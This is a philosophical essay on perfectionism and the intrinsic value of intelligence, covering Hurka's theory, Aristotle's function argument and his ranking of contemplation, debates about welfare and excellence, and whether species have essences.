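# Perfectionism and the Intrinsic Value of Intelligence

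## What perfectionism says is good

Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that developing and exercising excellent capacities, reason above all, is good in itself. It is unrelated to the everyday habit of fussing over details. Something is good in itself, or intrinsically valuable, if it has value apart from what it leads to. Perfectionists add that this value doesn't depend on anyone enjoying or wanting the thing. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, finds the view in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Leibniz, Marx, Nietzsche and G.E. Moore, among others, and lists knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals as goods that perfectionists have historically valued. Thomas Hurka's 1993 book, also titled *Perfectionism*, is the fullest modern statement of the view.

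### Pleasure, desire and excellence

Suppose a mathematician works for thirty years on a hard problem and finally solves it. She gets little pleasure from the work, which often bores her, and the solution brings more relief than joy. How much good did the mathematics add to her life?

A hedonist thinks that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so her thirty years in the field contained little that was directly good for her. If she would have enjoyed running a bakery more, then other things being equal that would have been the better life. A desire theorist thinks that if she wanted to solve the problem, solving it was good for her even if it brought her no joy. She must really have solved it, since a desire is fulfilled only when the thing desired comes about. But if she never cared about the problem and stayed in the field because her parents had pushed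 her into it, the desire theorist finds as little good in those thirty years as the hedonist does. The perfectionist thinks it was good that she came to understand something deep and did something very hard, whether or not she enjoyed the work or wanted to solve the problem.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp retells John Rawls's case of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The informed desire theory holds that the best life for her is the one she would desire if she knew all the relevant facts, which in this case is a life of counting grass. A hedonist will agree if she enjoys it enough, but a perfectionist finds almost nothing good in that life. Crisp treats the case as a point where argument ends, because some people, having thought about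 it, will simply accept that the grass-counter is living the best life for her.

Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, starts with an example that might persuade someone who hasn't already picked a side, in which a cult keeps children ignorant of the world. The guru may be benevolent, and the children may be happy and even, by luck, reach worthwhile goals. Most people would still think that the children's lives lack something important. A desire theorist can agree only if the children happen to have the right desires. A hedonist can't count the missing understanding as a loss in itself, because people can have the pleasant feeling of understanding something without understanding it.

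Robert Nozick's experience machine raises a similar objection to hedonism. It would give its user any experience she liked, including that of proving a great theorem, and Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. But the example doesn't favour perfectionism over desire theories, since a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem doesn't get what she wants on the machine. Crisp argues against desire theories by drawing on a remark of Aristotle's about the order of explanation. He says people want to write a great novel because they think doing so would be good, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy their desire.

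Hedonists can reply that people who aim straight at pleasure tend to miss it, and that those who believe mathematics or games matter for their own sake probably get more pleasure out of them. So hedonism can explain why the belief is useful even if it's false. Crisp thinks this is the hedonists' best reply, and that philosophers who dismiss hedonism after briefly considering the experience machine do so too quickly.

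Perfectionists and hedonists disagree much more about what makes things good than about which things to pursue. A hedonist might tell a mathematician to stick with mathematics because it will bring pleasure later. A perfectionist can count some pleasant experiences as good, as long as pleasure isn't the only good. But perfectionists hold that something can be good in a person's life even if that person neither likes nor wants it, and this claim gives rise to the charge that perfectionism ignores welfare.

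### Broad and narrow perfectionism

Why is the theorem good, if her enjoyment and her wishes don't make it so? Perfectionists give two kinds of answer, and Hurka names the theories accordingly. Broad perfectionism holds that certain excellences, such as knowledge and achievement, are good whether or not anyone enjoys or desires them, and may stop there, with a list. Narrow perfectionism says why they are on the list: they develop a being's nature. On the narrow version her understanding is good because it develops her reason, and reason is fundamental to the kind of being she is. (Hurka's 1993 theory, which derives the human good from human nature, is narrow.)

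Narrow perfectionists need an account of human nature that picks out the right capacities and explains their value. Critics such as Philip Kitcher doubt that biology leaves any human essence to appeal to. Broad perfectionists must explain why some goods are on their list and others aren't. Kauppinen finds a bare list disappointing. Guy Fletcher, who defends such lists, replies that explanations have to end somewhere and that in this area they end early. Hurka has since tried to shorten the list a little by treating knowledge and achievement as one value, a rational connection to reality. People have this connection when their beliefs come to match the world, as in knowledge, or when they make the world match their goals, as in achievement.

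Usage of the term "perfectionism" varies, although the narrow version is often presented as perfectionism proper. Gwen Bradford, in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016), points out that Rawls, in one of the first discussions under this name, wrote of achieving human excellence without saying that human nature establishes it. She adds that she would like to know what the key elements of perfectionism are. The choice between versions matters for nonhuman minds, because a narrow perfectionist has to settle what a given mind's nature is first, while a broad one can ask straight away whether it has knowledge.

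### Value, duty and the state

The same word also names a moral theory and a political doctrine. Steven Wall distinguishes these uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). The claim that the mathematician's theorem is good is about value. The claim that she ought to carry on with her work, or that other people ought to help her, is moral. The claim that the government should tax its citizens to pay for her institute, even though many of them see no point in pure mathematics, is political.

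Someone can accept the claim about value and reject many of the views that usually accompany it. Hurka's 1993 moral theory is agent-neutral, meaning it gives every agent the same goal (the greatest development of all human beings) with no extra weight for the agent's own perfection. Wall describes looser theories. One lets people favour their own perfection to a reasonable degree, another forbids sacrificing one person's capacities to develop someone else's, and a third makes perfection one moral principle among several. In politics, Wall thinks perfectionist ethics creates a presumption in favour of a state that promotes good ways of living, but this presumption can fail, for instance if the state's efforts would be self-defeating. Crisp's entry points out that a person can consistently hold a highly elitist view of the good life and be a strict liberal about interference. On some readings,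 John Stuart Mill came close to holding both views.

The charge that perfectionism would favour replacing human beings with superior minds depends on more than a ranking of minds by excellence. It also depends on a rule about promoting what ranks highest, which can be disputed separately from the ranking.

### An excellent life and a life good for its owner

A person's welfare, or well-being, is what is good *for* that person. Crisp gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a life might be excellent without going well for the person who leads it. If the mathematician lost her friends and her health by spending thirty years on the problem, her life may have been magnificent and also rather bad for her. Wall separates excellence from well-being because an excellent life may require someone to give up some of her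 own well-being for the sake of other people or other goods. He therefore characterises perfectionism by the broader notion, excellence.

Perfectionists disagree about whether their view is a theory of well-being or of intrinsic value. Bradford, in *Problems for Perfectionism*, defines it as a view about well-being. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, also writes about well-being and contrasts his topic with Hurka's, which is intrinsic value. Hurka has argued repeatedly that philosophers should drop the notion of "good for". The argument goes back to Moore, who claimed that when I call pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure I get is good or that my getting it is good. Crisp answers that Moore assumed what he needed to prove, that plain "good" is enough without "good for".

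von Kriegstein (2024), in *Perfection and Success*, suggests that the label hardly matters, because Hurka and the well-being theorists are interested in the same questions. That seems too quick. It's perfectly possible to admire the joyless mathematician's life and still wonder what was in it for her. If perfectionism is a theory of excellence only, its defenders can admit that her welfare was low, and then they need some further theory to say how much that matters. If it's a theory of welfare, they have to insist that a career she barely enjoyed was good for her, which is a harder thing to believe.

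On a third view, great science and art have value beyond anything they do for anyone's life. Wall calls this nonhumanistic perfectionism and, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, classifies it as broad perfectionism. The other perfectionists discussed here locate the good in somebody's life. On the nonhumanistic view, the mathematician's proof is valuable even if she dies before publishing it and nobody ever opens the notebook it is in. Crisp describes a world that contains only a Vermeer and asks his readers to set aside any doubts about whether a painting can be good where there is no one to look at it, which many will find hard to do.

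### Capacity, exercise and product

"Intelligence is good in itself" can mean that it's good to have the capacity, to exercise it well, or to achieve results with it. A mathematician with an extraordinary mind who spends her days watching television has only the capacity. If she reasons superbly for years without proving her theorem, she also exercises it well, and if she proves the theorem, she has the result too.

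Definitions of intelligence are mostly about the capacity. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a paper from August 2026 on the value of general intelligence, collects several: the general factor that psychologists extract from test scores, an agent's capacity to achieve goals across many environments, and the efficiency with which a system picks up new skills. All of them treat intelligence as a property that a system has, whatever it happens to be doing. (David Klotz himself prefers to use the word as a judgement on how a system behaves in a particular situation.)

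Most perfectionists instead value developing or exercising human capacities. Kauppinen quotes two textbook definitions of the view. According to one, the development of certain human capacities is good; according to the other, their exercise and development is. He takes both to describe something that people do by engaging in activities. A person who never uses her reason misses out on this good, however well she could reason. So, like the television-watcher, a mind that merely has great problem-solving power does not yet have what most perfectionists value.

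The exercise must also be good by the standards of the capacity, but the word "excellent" poses a small problem for perfectionists. Bradford used to write that the *excellent* exercise of human capacities is what has value, and later mostly dropped the adjective. Von Kriegstein guesses that this is because "excellent" is already a value word, so a theory that hopes to derive the good from plain facts about human nature can't rely on it.

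Kauppinen imagines two people who reason equally well in trying to make a room-temperature superconductor, but one succeeds and the other fails because of impurities in the available materials. If only the exercise of our capacities counts, the project adds exactly the same amount of value to both lives, and Kauppinen thinks this can't be right. Von Kriegstein makes the same objection about knowledge. A careful thinker with misleading evidence ends up with a justified false belief, yet she has exercised her reason as much as a luckier colleague who ends up with the truth. If only exercise counts, skilful thinking and justified belief are valuable, but there is no explanation of why knowledge is any better. Von Kriegstein thinks that perfectionists of this kind should accept this consequence, though he considers it a serious drawback because nearly everyone believes that achievement is better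 than failure even when only luck separates them.

Some perfectionists have changed the theory instead. In 2021 Bradford proposed separating capacities, activities and outputs, and counting outputs such as knowledge as basic goods alongside the activities. Kauppinen follows George Sher in saying that the value lies in exercising capacities successfully, and adds that the success must come from the person's competence. On his account, practical reason succeeds when someone competently pursues an end worth the trouble and achieves it because of that competence. Theoretical reason succeeds when someone competently reaches a correct, unified explanation of a subject that matters enough. A lucky guess at the theorem would fail this test, as would a correct proof copied by someone who couldn't follow it. So even the perfectionists who care about results mostly value results that come from someone's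 good reasoning. Only the nonhumanistic view would value the proof in the notebook regardless of how it was produced.

### Usefulness and survival

People often praise intelligence for its instrumental value, or usefulness as a means, citing medicine, agriculture and the spread of human beings to every continent. These achievements don't show that intelligence has intrinsic value, or value for its own sake. Klotz distinguishes both kinds of value from survival value, which is a trait's contribution to the persistence of the species that has it.

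Klotz concludes that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is an open question and possibly negative. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Mammals with larger brains run a higher risk of extinction, because larger brains come with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Paleontologists who study survival in mass extinctions cite small bodies, varied diets and wide geographic range, but not intelligence. Humans have also invented several ways to wipe themselves out. The horseshoe crab comparison is a bit unfair, because it sets a group of related genera against a single species, and Klotz concedes that the surviving lineages are by definition the lucky ones. But the modest conclusion, that 300,000 years is too short a record to prove much, looks right.

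Suppose that the stronger conclusion is right too, and intelligence tends to kill off the species that have it. Would that refute perfectionism? Klotz considers the objection that understanding, aesthetic experience and moral reasoning may be valuable whether or not they help a species last, and he partly grants it. His replies concern other matters. He says that his argument undermines the practical case for building artificial general intelligence, that the goods of understanding might not outweigh the risks, and that whoever creates a mind has obligations to it. All three bear on what people should build. None gives a reason to think that understanding isn't good in itself, and the second takes for granted that it might be. (The first reply also blurs Klotz's own distinction. A machine that cured a disease next year would be useful even if it did nothing for the human species' prospects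 over the next million years.)

Survival matters to a perfectionist as a means, because an extinct species cannot do mathematics. If Klotz's more pessimistic hypothesis is true, humans will do mathematics for fewer centuries than one might have hoped.

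## Aristotle on the human function and the highest activity

Narrow perfectionism descends from Aristotle, and mostly from one page of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. In Book 1, chapter 7, he asks what the highest human good is. He says that calling it happiness is a platitude until someone explains what happiness consists in. His word, *eudaimonia*, means living well and has less to do with mood than the English word. His explanation, which scholars call the function argument, starts from what human beings characteristically do. In the last book, he argues that the best human activity is contemplation, which humans share with the gods. So Aristotle judges a person both by human nature and by how close she comes to something better than human.

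### From function to virtue

Aristotle begins his argument with craftsmen. A flute-player's work is to play the flute, and a good flute-player plays it well. He thinks that if a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. The Greek word for function, *ergon*, is an ordinary word for work and can mean either an activity or a product, such as a sculptor's statue. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, defends an "achievement interpretation" of the argument and describes the human good as the best thing humans can achieve in action. Whichever sense Aristotle has in mind, the premise is hard to fault as an account of how people judge flute-players and eyes.

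Aristotle's argument also requires that human beings have a function, and he supports this premise with little more than rhetorical questions. He asks whether a human being could have no function when carpenters and shoemakers have them, and whether the whole person must not have one, as the eye, the hand and the foot do. A sceptic can reply that human beings have no function. Shoemakers have a function because other people need shoes, and eyes have one because animals need to see, but nobody needs human beings for anything in that way. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, makes the premise easier to accept by taking a thing's function to be how it does what it does, rather than a purpose it serves. Aristotle then needs to claim only that there is a characteristically human way of living.

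Even that claim depends on his view of nature. He thought that natural things, such as acorns, contain the principle of their own development, and that members of a kind both tend towards their mature form and ought to reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, this idea of a fully developed form makes no sense in evolutionary terms. Evolution depends on variation within a population, and biologists have no reason to single out one variant as the form that the others have failed to reach.

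Modern Aristotelians have answered this objection from biology in several ways. Rosalind Hursthouse points out that botanists and ethologists still call individual plants and animals flourishing or defective, and says that ethics need only consider humans as they are now and have been for the past few millennia. Michael Thompson argues that we don't get the concept of the human life form from biology, because we already rely on it when we understand ourselves as creatures that breathe and eat. Martha Nussbaum uses ethical judgement to decide which features belong to human nature. Her reply is the safest against biologists, but narrow perfectionists can't use it, because they would be arguing in a circle if they used their views about what is good to decide what human nature is.

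Aristotle finds the human function by elimination. He is looking for what is special to humans, so he rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. This leaves a life of action involving reason. Bernard Williams later objected to identifying the function by what is special to humans, since humans have any number of trivial distinguishing properties. Aristotle's own biological works list some, including blinking, hair on both eyelids and fleshy buttocks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

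Reason doesn't fit the requirement neatly anyway. In his biology Aristotle grants other animals some practical intelligence, though less than humans have. He reserves deliberation and mathematics for humans, but he also holds that slaves, whom he counts as human, have no deliberative faculty. So by his account no form of reason belongs to all humans and only to humans. If humans share contemplation with the gods, it isn't special to humans either, and J.L. Ackrill remarked that practical reason has the better claim. One reply is that a property can be special relative to a particular comparison, a usage Aristotle allows in his *Topics*. In this chapter he compares humans only with plants and other animals, none of which contemplate.

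It seems better to argue that reason shapes the rest of human life than that it is unique to humans. People eat, as horses do, but they also plan meals, keep fasts and consider their health. Reason is therefore central to how humans live even if some other creature reasons too, while blinking is not, because it doesn't shape other activities in this way. This leaves open whether reason is the only such capacity, since language and sociability look just as pervasive.

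Having reason can mean having the capacity or using it, and Aristotle takes the human function to be its use. He adds that an ordinary lyre-player and an excellent one have the same kind of function, but the excellent one performs it well. An excellent human being therefore performs rational activity well, which means performing it with the virtue proper to it. He concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and, if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete. This activity must also fill a complete life, since a short period of it doesn't make a person happy.

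"Virtue" translates *aretē*, which means excellence of any kind, so the argument so far gives no reason to be honest or courageous. A swindler may reason superbly. Aristotle addresses this problem later, in Book VI, where he distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness and denies that anyone can have practical wisdom without being good. Someone who doubts that last claim could accept the whole function argument and still think that a brilliant swindler is living well.

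### A good human being and what is good for one

In 1957 the philosopher P. Glassen raised an objection that applies even if every step so far is sound. The function argument seems to explain what a good human being is, whereas Aristotle was supposed to be asking what is good *for* a human being. A good flute-player plays well, for example, but playing well may ruin her wrists. *aristotle and immoralism* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, says that scholars disagree about the objection's importance. David Bostock seems to regard it as the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while others aren't bothered by it at all.

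Readers who aren't bothered by Glassen's objection may think that Aristotle never intended the two questions to have different answers. For Aristotle, "happiness" already means living well and doing well, and he finds it natural that someone who does well has what is good for her. But Glassen asks him to justify that assumption.

In her 1988 defence of the argument, Jennifer Whiting bases her reply on the difference between roles and natural kinds. A flute-player can give up the flute, and should if her wrists are bad, but she can't give up being human. What is good for her can therefore differ from what makes her a good flute-player, but Whiting thinks that what benefits a living thing depends on what kind of thing it is. This works well for an oak, since it's hard to say what could be good for an oak apart from growing as a healthy oak does. It works less well for social animals. Hursthouse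 judges them partly by their survival and partly by what they contribute to their group and to the continuance of the species. These can conflict, as when a worker honeybee does what good worker bees do by stinging a bear and dies as a result.

Korsgaard's view of rational action suggests another reply. She thinks that human beings can't act without taking a position on whether their desires give them reasons. On this view, someone who reasons badly fails at running her own life, and doesn't only fall short of a standard for members of her species. This brings being a good human being closer to having what is good for a human being, but mainly for practical reason. A mathematician who spends thirty joyless years on a theorem needs good practical reasoning to decide whether to carry on, and she might well conclude that she should stop.

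Aristotle would probably have rejected this description of her case. He holds that people who love virtuous activity find it pleasant in itself and don't need pleasure from elsewhere. The first great perfectionist therefore includes enjoyment in the good life, but he isn't a hedonist, because he doesn't think pleasure is what makes the activity good.

### Contemplation and the divine

Which rational activity is best? In the seventh chapter of *Book 10* Aristotle answers that it is contemplation, or *theōria*. By this he means dwelling on truths that one already understands, and he expects people who have knowledge to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it. (Many working mathematicians would say the opposite.)

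Aristotle gives several arguments that contemplation is the highest activity. It exercises the best element in us, the understanding, and its objects are the best things that can be known. People can keep it up longer than any other activity. It is the most pleasant virtuous activity, and its own pleasure strengthens it. It is also the most self-sufficient, because a just person needs other people to treat justly, whereas a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps she does it better with colleagues. It produces nothing beyond itself, so people love it only for its own sake. Finally, happiness seems to belong to leisure. People fight in order to have peace, since only someone murderous would start a war for the sake of fighting, and they likewise work in order to have leisure.

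The argument that we can contemplate more continuously than we can do anything else is weak, because many people can garden for longer than they can think about geometry. The argument that contemplation has no further end is stronger, but Aristotle overstates it when he says that political and military actions are not desirable for their own sake, since one chapter earlier he counted noble deeds among the things that are. His more careful point is that a statesman acts partly to achieve a further result and partly fails if it doesn't come about, whereas someone who contemplates seeks no further result.

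In the function argument, Aristotle asked what kind of life belongs to human beings in particular. But his arguments about objects, continuity and self-sufficiency, if they work, give any creature that can contemplate a reason to rank contemplation highest. Aristotle notices this and goes further, saying that a life of contemplation would be better than a merely human one, and that a person lives it "insofar as something divine is present in him". He rejects the advice that humans should think only about human things. He says they should make themselves immortal as far as they can, and live by the best thing in them, however small it is in bulk.

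A few lines later, Aristotle says that this divine element, the understanding, seems to be what each of us really is, because it is our authoritative and better part. It would then be strange to choose some other life over one's own. So contemplation is best for a human being, provided that understanding is most of all what a human being is. The proviso matters because without it Aristotle would have shown only that a god's activity is better than ours, not that imitating it is good for a human being.

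In the next chapter, X.8, Aristotle ranks the life of practical virtue as happy in a secondary way, because courage and generosity belong to a creature with a body, passions and neighbours. He supports this by considering the gods. He thinks it absurd to imagine them signing contracts, returning deposits, being brave, or restraining appetites they don't have. Yet everyone supposes that they are alive and active, not asleep like the mythical Endymion. Since he rules out both practical action and making things, only contemplation is left. Aristotle also argued by elimination in Book I, where he set aside the activities that humans share with plants and animals. He concludes here that human lives are happy to the extent that they contain something like the gods' activity, and that other animals have no share in happiness because they can't contemplate.

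Book XII (Lambda) of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* describes the divine life. A set of extracts titled *The Ascension to the Prime Mover throughout the Motion's Analysis* includes the main chapters in W.D. Ross's translation. Aristotle argues that the eternal motion of the heavens needs an eternal, unmoved mover, which causes motion in the way that an object of love does. He says that this god always lives a life like the best that humans enjoy for only a short time, and is in a better state than humans ever are.

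Bordt argues in *Why Aristotle's God Is Not the Unmoved Mover* that it is a mistake to identify Aristotle's god by what it moves. God's activity is thinking. The passage at 1072b14–26 (the page, column and lines in Immanuel Bekker's edition) also treats this activity as a life and not merely a mode of existence, as André Laks notes in a comment quoted in *God as Pure Thinking*, a study of those lines.

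In chapter 9 of *Metaphysics* XII, Aristotle asks what god thinks about. He reasons that a god who thought of nothing would be no more dignified than a sleeper. If god were only a capacity for thought, thinking without a break would be tiring, and god's value would depend on whatever set the capacity to work. If god thought about something better than itself, that thing would be the most precious thing there is. Aristotle concludes that god thinks of itself, and that its thinking is "a thinking on thinking". He sees that this sounds empty, because knowledge is normally knowledge of something else. He replies that where no matter is involved, as with the definitions that theoretical sciences study, the thought and its object are the same. This reply doesn't quite explain what the divine thought contains, and scholars still argue about whether it includes any knowledge of the world.

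Aristotle ranks the god of *Metaphysics* Lambda highest because it is always fully engaged in contemplation, which humans manage now and then. The human and divine minds do the same sort of thing, for different lengths of time and perhaps to different degrees, so he can compare them on one scale, which is the beginning of a species-neutral standard. This god fits none of the modern definitions of intelligence that Klotz collects, since it doesn't acquire skills or solve problems and has no goals left to reach.

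Wall's entry on perfectionism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Aristotle as a narrow perfectionist. That is right about Book I, but the human nature in question may not be biological. Later philosophers developed the non-biological side of his thought. Aquinas counted human beings as rational substances, a kind that also includes angels and God, and Kant wrote of rational beings, including humans. The encyclopedia's entry on human nature explains that, on the most radical version of this view, aliens and synthetically created agents could belong to the same kind as us without any common ancestry.

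### One activity or many

Aristotle regards contemplation as the best activity, which raises the question of whether happiness consists of contemplation alone. W.F.R. Hardie's 1965 article "The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics" set the terms of the modern debate by distinguishing inclusive ends from dominant ends. An inclusive end is a whole made up of several goods, such as a life that combines friendship, politics and philosophy in a sensible order. A dominant end is one good that takes priority over the others. Hardie thought that Aristotle had glimpsed the inclusive idea but explicitly made philosophy the dominant end.

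Ackrill replied in "Aristotle on Eudaimonia" (1974) that the end is inclusive, at least in Book I. He pointed out that one thing can be for the sake of another by being part of it, as putting is for the sake of playing golf. Virtuous actions could be for the sake of happiness in this way without being mere means to it. He also relied on Aristotle's remark, just before the function argument, that happiness is self-sufficient, meaning that it makes a life lack nothing and can't be improved by adding another good. Contemplation alone doesn't seem to meet this standard, since a contemplative life with friends looks better than one without.

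Much of the dispute concerns the word *teleion* in the conclusion of the function argument, where Aristotle describes the best virtue as also the most *teleion*. The word can mean complete, perfect or final. If it means complete, Aristotle may be thinking of all the virtues together, which is the inclusive reading. Baker translates the phrase as "most end-like", which suggests a single virtue whose exercise is most fully an end in itself, and so points ahead to contemplation. Evidence for the inclusive reading comes from Aristotle's other ethical treatise, the *Eudemian Ethics*, which defines happiness as the activity of a complete life in accordance with complete virtue, and explains completeness by contrasting a whole with a part. But in the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle says that if there are several virtues, we should look to the best one, which would be an odd way to refer to all of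 them.

The dominant reading has trouble accounting for morality. If only contemplation counts, it seems that a philosopher should betray a friend to gain a few quiet hours for it. Richard Kraut, who defends a version of the reading in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), denies that Aristotle is committed to this. He argues that even if contemplation is the highest good, it doesn't follow that people should promote their own contemplation by any means available. X.8 supports him, since Aristotle says there that the contemplator, being human and living among other people, chooses to act virtuously. Gabriel Richardson Lear, in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* (2004), adds that morally virtuous action can be worth choosing for itself because it approximates contemplation. Her proposal explains why the second-best life counts as happy, though it isn't obvious how courage in battle approximates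 theoretical thought.

The dominant reading fits Book X better than the inclusive reading does, and Book I allows either. Ackrill himself thought that Aristotle never explained how to combine contemplation with practical virtue, and blamed this on Aristotle's picture of human beings as animals with something divine inside them. A perfectionist who wants only the human standard can keep the inclusive account of Book I and drop the theology, but she then loses Aristotle's reason for ranking theoretical understanding above everything else that people do well.

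### Becoming a god

In two passages about friendship, Aristotle considers whether people should wish to become gods if a god's life is better than a human life. In VIII.7, at 1159a5–12, he asks whether friends really wish each other the greatest goods, such as being a god. Friendship can't survive the distance between a god and a human, so anyone whose wish came true would lose a friend. He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the wisher's loss. A friend wishes someone good for that person's own sake, so that person must remain the sort of being he is. A friend will therefore wish him the greatest goods he can have as a human being, though perhaps not all of them, Aristotle adds, because everyone wishes goods most of all for himself.

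In the other passage (IX.4, 1166a19–23), Aristotle describes the good person's attitude to himself. In the translation of *Book 9*, no one would choose "to possess the whole world" if he first had to become someone else. The Greek phrase is simply "to have everything". Aristotle then adds, in a puzzling parenthesis, that god already has the good. This probably means that god's having the good now doesn't give it to me. If I became another being who had everything, that being would have it, and I would be no better off.

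Neither passage contradicts the claim that a god's life is better. Aristotle is writing about what a person can want for himself or for a friend, and he seems right that a good I could have only by ceasing to exist isn't good for me. Someone who cares about how much excellence the world contains, whoever has it, could accept this and still prefer a world with more gods and fewer humans. Aristotle never tells anyone to promote excellence in that agent-neutral way, and his theology leaves no opportunity to do so, since the best mind is eternal and doesn't need anyone to bring it about.

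Nicomachean Ethics VIII.7 and IX.4 set different limits on how far a person may change. In VIII.7 the friend must remain human. In IX.4 the good person must remain whatever he is, and Aristotle adds that the intellect is what each of us is, or is most of all. Someone who lost his body and appetites but kept his understanding would fail the condition in VIII.7 but might meet the one in IX.4. However, the thinking part in IX.4 may be the practical reason with which a person runs his life, and a life of pure contemplation might not preserve that. In X.7 Aristotle encourages this kind of change by advising people to become immortal as far as they can, but he doesn't say at what point a person who followed the advice would become someone else.

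## Hurka's derivation of the good from human nature

Aristotle held that a living thing's mature form was also the form it ought to reach. Hurka wanted to keep Aristotle's claim that rational activity is good because of what human beings are, but without that view of nature. In *On Normative Ethics*, Hurka (2014) recalls that he encountered perfectionism in the work of Aristotle, Leibniz and Hegel as a student in Toronto, and that hardly any analytic philosopher was discussing it when he reached Oxford in the 1970s. He thought he could rehabilitate it with Saul Kripke's account of essential properties. His 1993 book grew out of the two theses he wrote at Oxford.

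Von Kriegstein follows the philosopher Dale Dorsey in dividing the derivation into three steps. The first is the principle that it is good for a human being to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature. The second identifies those capacities, and the third explains what it means to develop and exercise each of them. Only the principle is supposed to be a claim about value. As George Sher warned, a perfectionist argues in a circle if she picks out the central capacities by asking which ones are good to exercise.

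### Distinctive and essential properties

Many perfectionists have looked for human nature in what sets humans apart from other animals. Bernard Williams thought that anyone who did this without preconceptions could end up urging people to spend as much time as possible making fire, or to have sex without regard to season. These activities are distinctively human, but they don't seem to be the point of a good life.

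Another problem with distinctiveness is that it makes the human good depend on what other species can do. If biologists discovered that dolphins do geometry, geometry would no longer be part of human nature, even though nothing about humans had changed. Fletcher adds that there may be no capacity that only humans have, in which case there would be no human nature.

Hurka appeals to essential properties instead. In Kripke's sense, a property is essential to a kind if nothing could belong to that kind without having it. Nothing could be gold without 79 protons in each nucleus, for example, but gold could be a different colour. This criterion excludes the traits in Williams's examples, since a person who has never lit a fire is human, and so would be the members of a tribe with a mating season. It also excludes some morally bad distinctive traits, such as killing animals for fun, since many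 humans never do it.

But essence alone is too broad a criterion. Nothing could be human without being identical to itself or taking up space, yet being identical to oneself doesn't make anyone's life better, and no one can get better at it. Hurka considers requiring properties to be both essential and distinctive. That would exclude self-identity, which everything has, but it would bring back the problem of the geometrical dolphins.

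Hurka's solution is to keep only the essential properties that are "conditioned on" humans' being living things. A property belongs to human nature if no human could lack it and humans have it only because they are alive. This excludes being identical to oneself and taking up space, since a stone has those properties too. The restriction looks a little convenient, but it has some justification, since the question was what makes a human *life* good.

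The criterion concerns how *humans* come to have a property. A stricter version would keep only properties that nothing lifeless could ever have. If a lifeless machine could reason, reason would then not count as part of human nature, which is the same problem the dolphins raised.

### Body, theory and practice

Hurka thinks that, by this criterion, human nature has three parts. Humans necessarily have a certain kind of living body, whose organs work together to keep it alive. They also have theoretical rationality, the capacity to form beliefs from evidence, and practical rationality, the capacity to form intentions and act on them. Hurka means sophisticated versions of these two capacities, which allow for beliefs about general laws and distant places, and for plans that take years to carry out. A dog that believes there is food in its bowl and goes to get it has simpler versions of both.

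Unlike Aristotle, Hurka doesn't exclude what humans share with other living things, so he counts physical excellence, most obviously in athletics, as good in itself. The mathematician who spent thirty years on her theorem did well in both kinds of rationality, but perhaps badly in physical excellence if working at her desk ruined her back. Fletcher pairs the claim that developing these capacities is good with the claim that diminishing them is bad. A stroke would then be bad in itself for its victim, apart from any frustration it caused her.

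The last step, from capacities to goods, is less mechanical than the earlier steps. According to von Kriegstein, Hurka claims only that knowledge is the most valuable of several plausible ways to understand the exercise of theoretical rationality. Ranking knowledge above the alternatives is already a judgement about value, made in the part of the argument where Sher's warning applies. Hurka goes on to measure knowledge and achievement largely by how far-reaching and well organised they are.

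Moral virtue isn't on the 1993 list. Hurka rejects the traditional view that a person can perfect herself only by treating other people well, so a swindler who plans brilliantly has something good in his life to that extent. Hurka accepts this conclusion, which Aristotle tried to avoid. Under Hurka's agent-neutral theory, however, the swindler still has a duty to promote other people's perfection.

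### How to find an essence

Hurka proposes to find the human essence by asking which properties the best explanations of human behaviour rely on. Similarly, chemists treat atomic number as the essence of gold because it explains so much else about gold, including its colour, its density and the acids that dissolve it.

The mathematician moved to Göttingen because she intended to solve a problem and believed that someone there could help her. Beliefs and intentions also explain why a man goes out for milk and why a government raises taxes. They even explain why people make fires, since people believe that fire will warm them or cook their dinner, but fire-making itself explains very little. A person with no views about how to live could find out what explains human actions, so this inquiry seems to offer a way round Sher's circle.

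Even if the inquiry succeeds, it doesn't follow that people ought to develop the human essence, or that it is good when they do. Someone could agree with every explanation above and see nothing valuable in being rational. Looking back, Hurka stresses that the book began with the substantive moral principle that whatever human nature turns out to involve is valuable, and didn't try to derive the good directly from facts about human nature.

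This puts Hurka in roughly the same logical position as a hedonist, who starts from the principle that pleasure is good and leaves psychologists to find out what people enjoy. So the complaint that "natural" doesn't mean "good" is no objection to his view. But he still has to give readers some reason to accept his principle, and the principle, combined with the facts about human nature, must produce a believable list of goods.

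### Species without essences

Philip Kitcher's *Essence and perfection* (1999) objects, among other things, that species don't have essences of the kind Hurka's theory needs. A structural property settles whether a sample is gold, but the members of a species differ in their genes, anatomy and behaviour, and no set of such traits belongs to all of them and to nothing else. Since the 1980s most philosophers of biology have held that an organism belongs to its species because of its ancestry. Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths wrote in 1999 that there was close to a consensus on this. Michael Devitt quotes them in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism* (2021) and argues that the consensus is wrong.

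If the majority view is right, descent from certain ancestors makes someone human. This property meets Hurka's criterion, because no human could lack it and humans have it only because they are living things that other living things produced. But nobody can develop her ancestry or exercise it well, so if human nature consisted of ancestry, perfectionists would have nothing to recommend.

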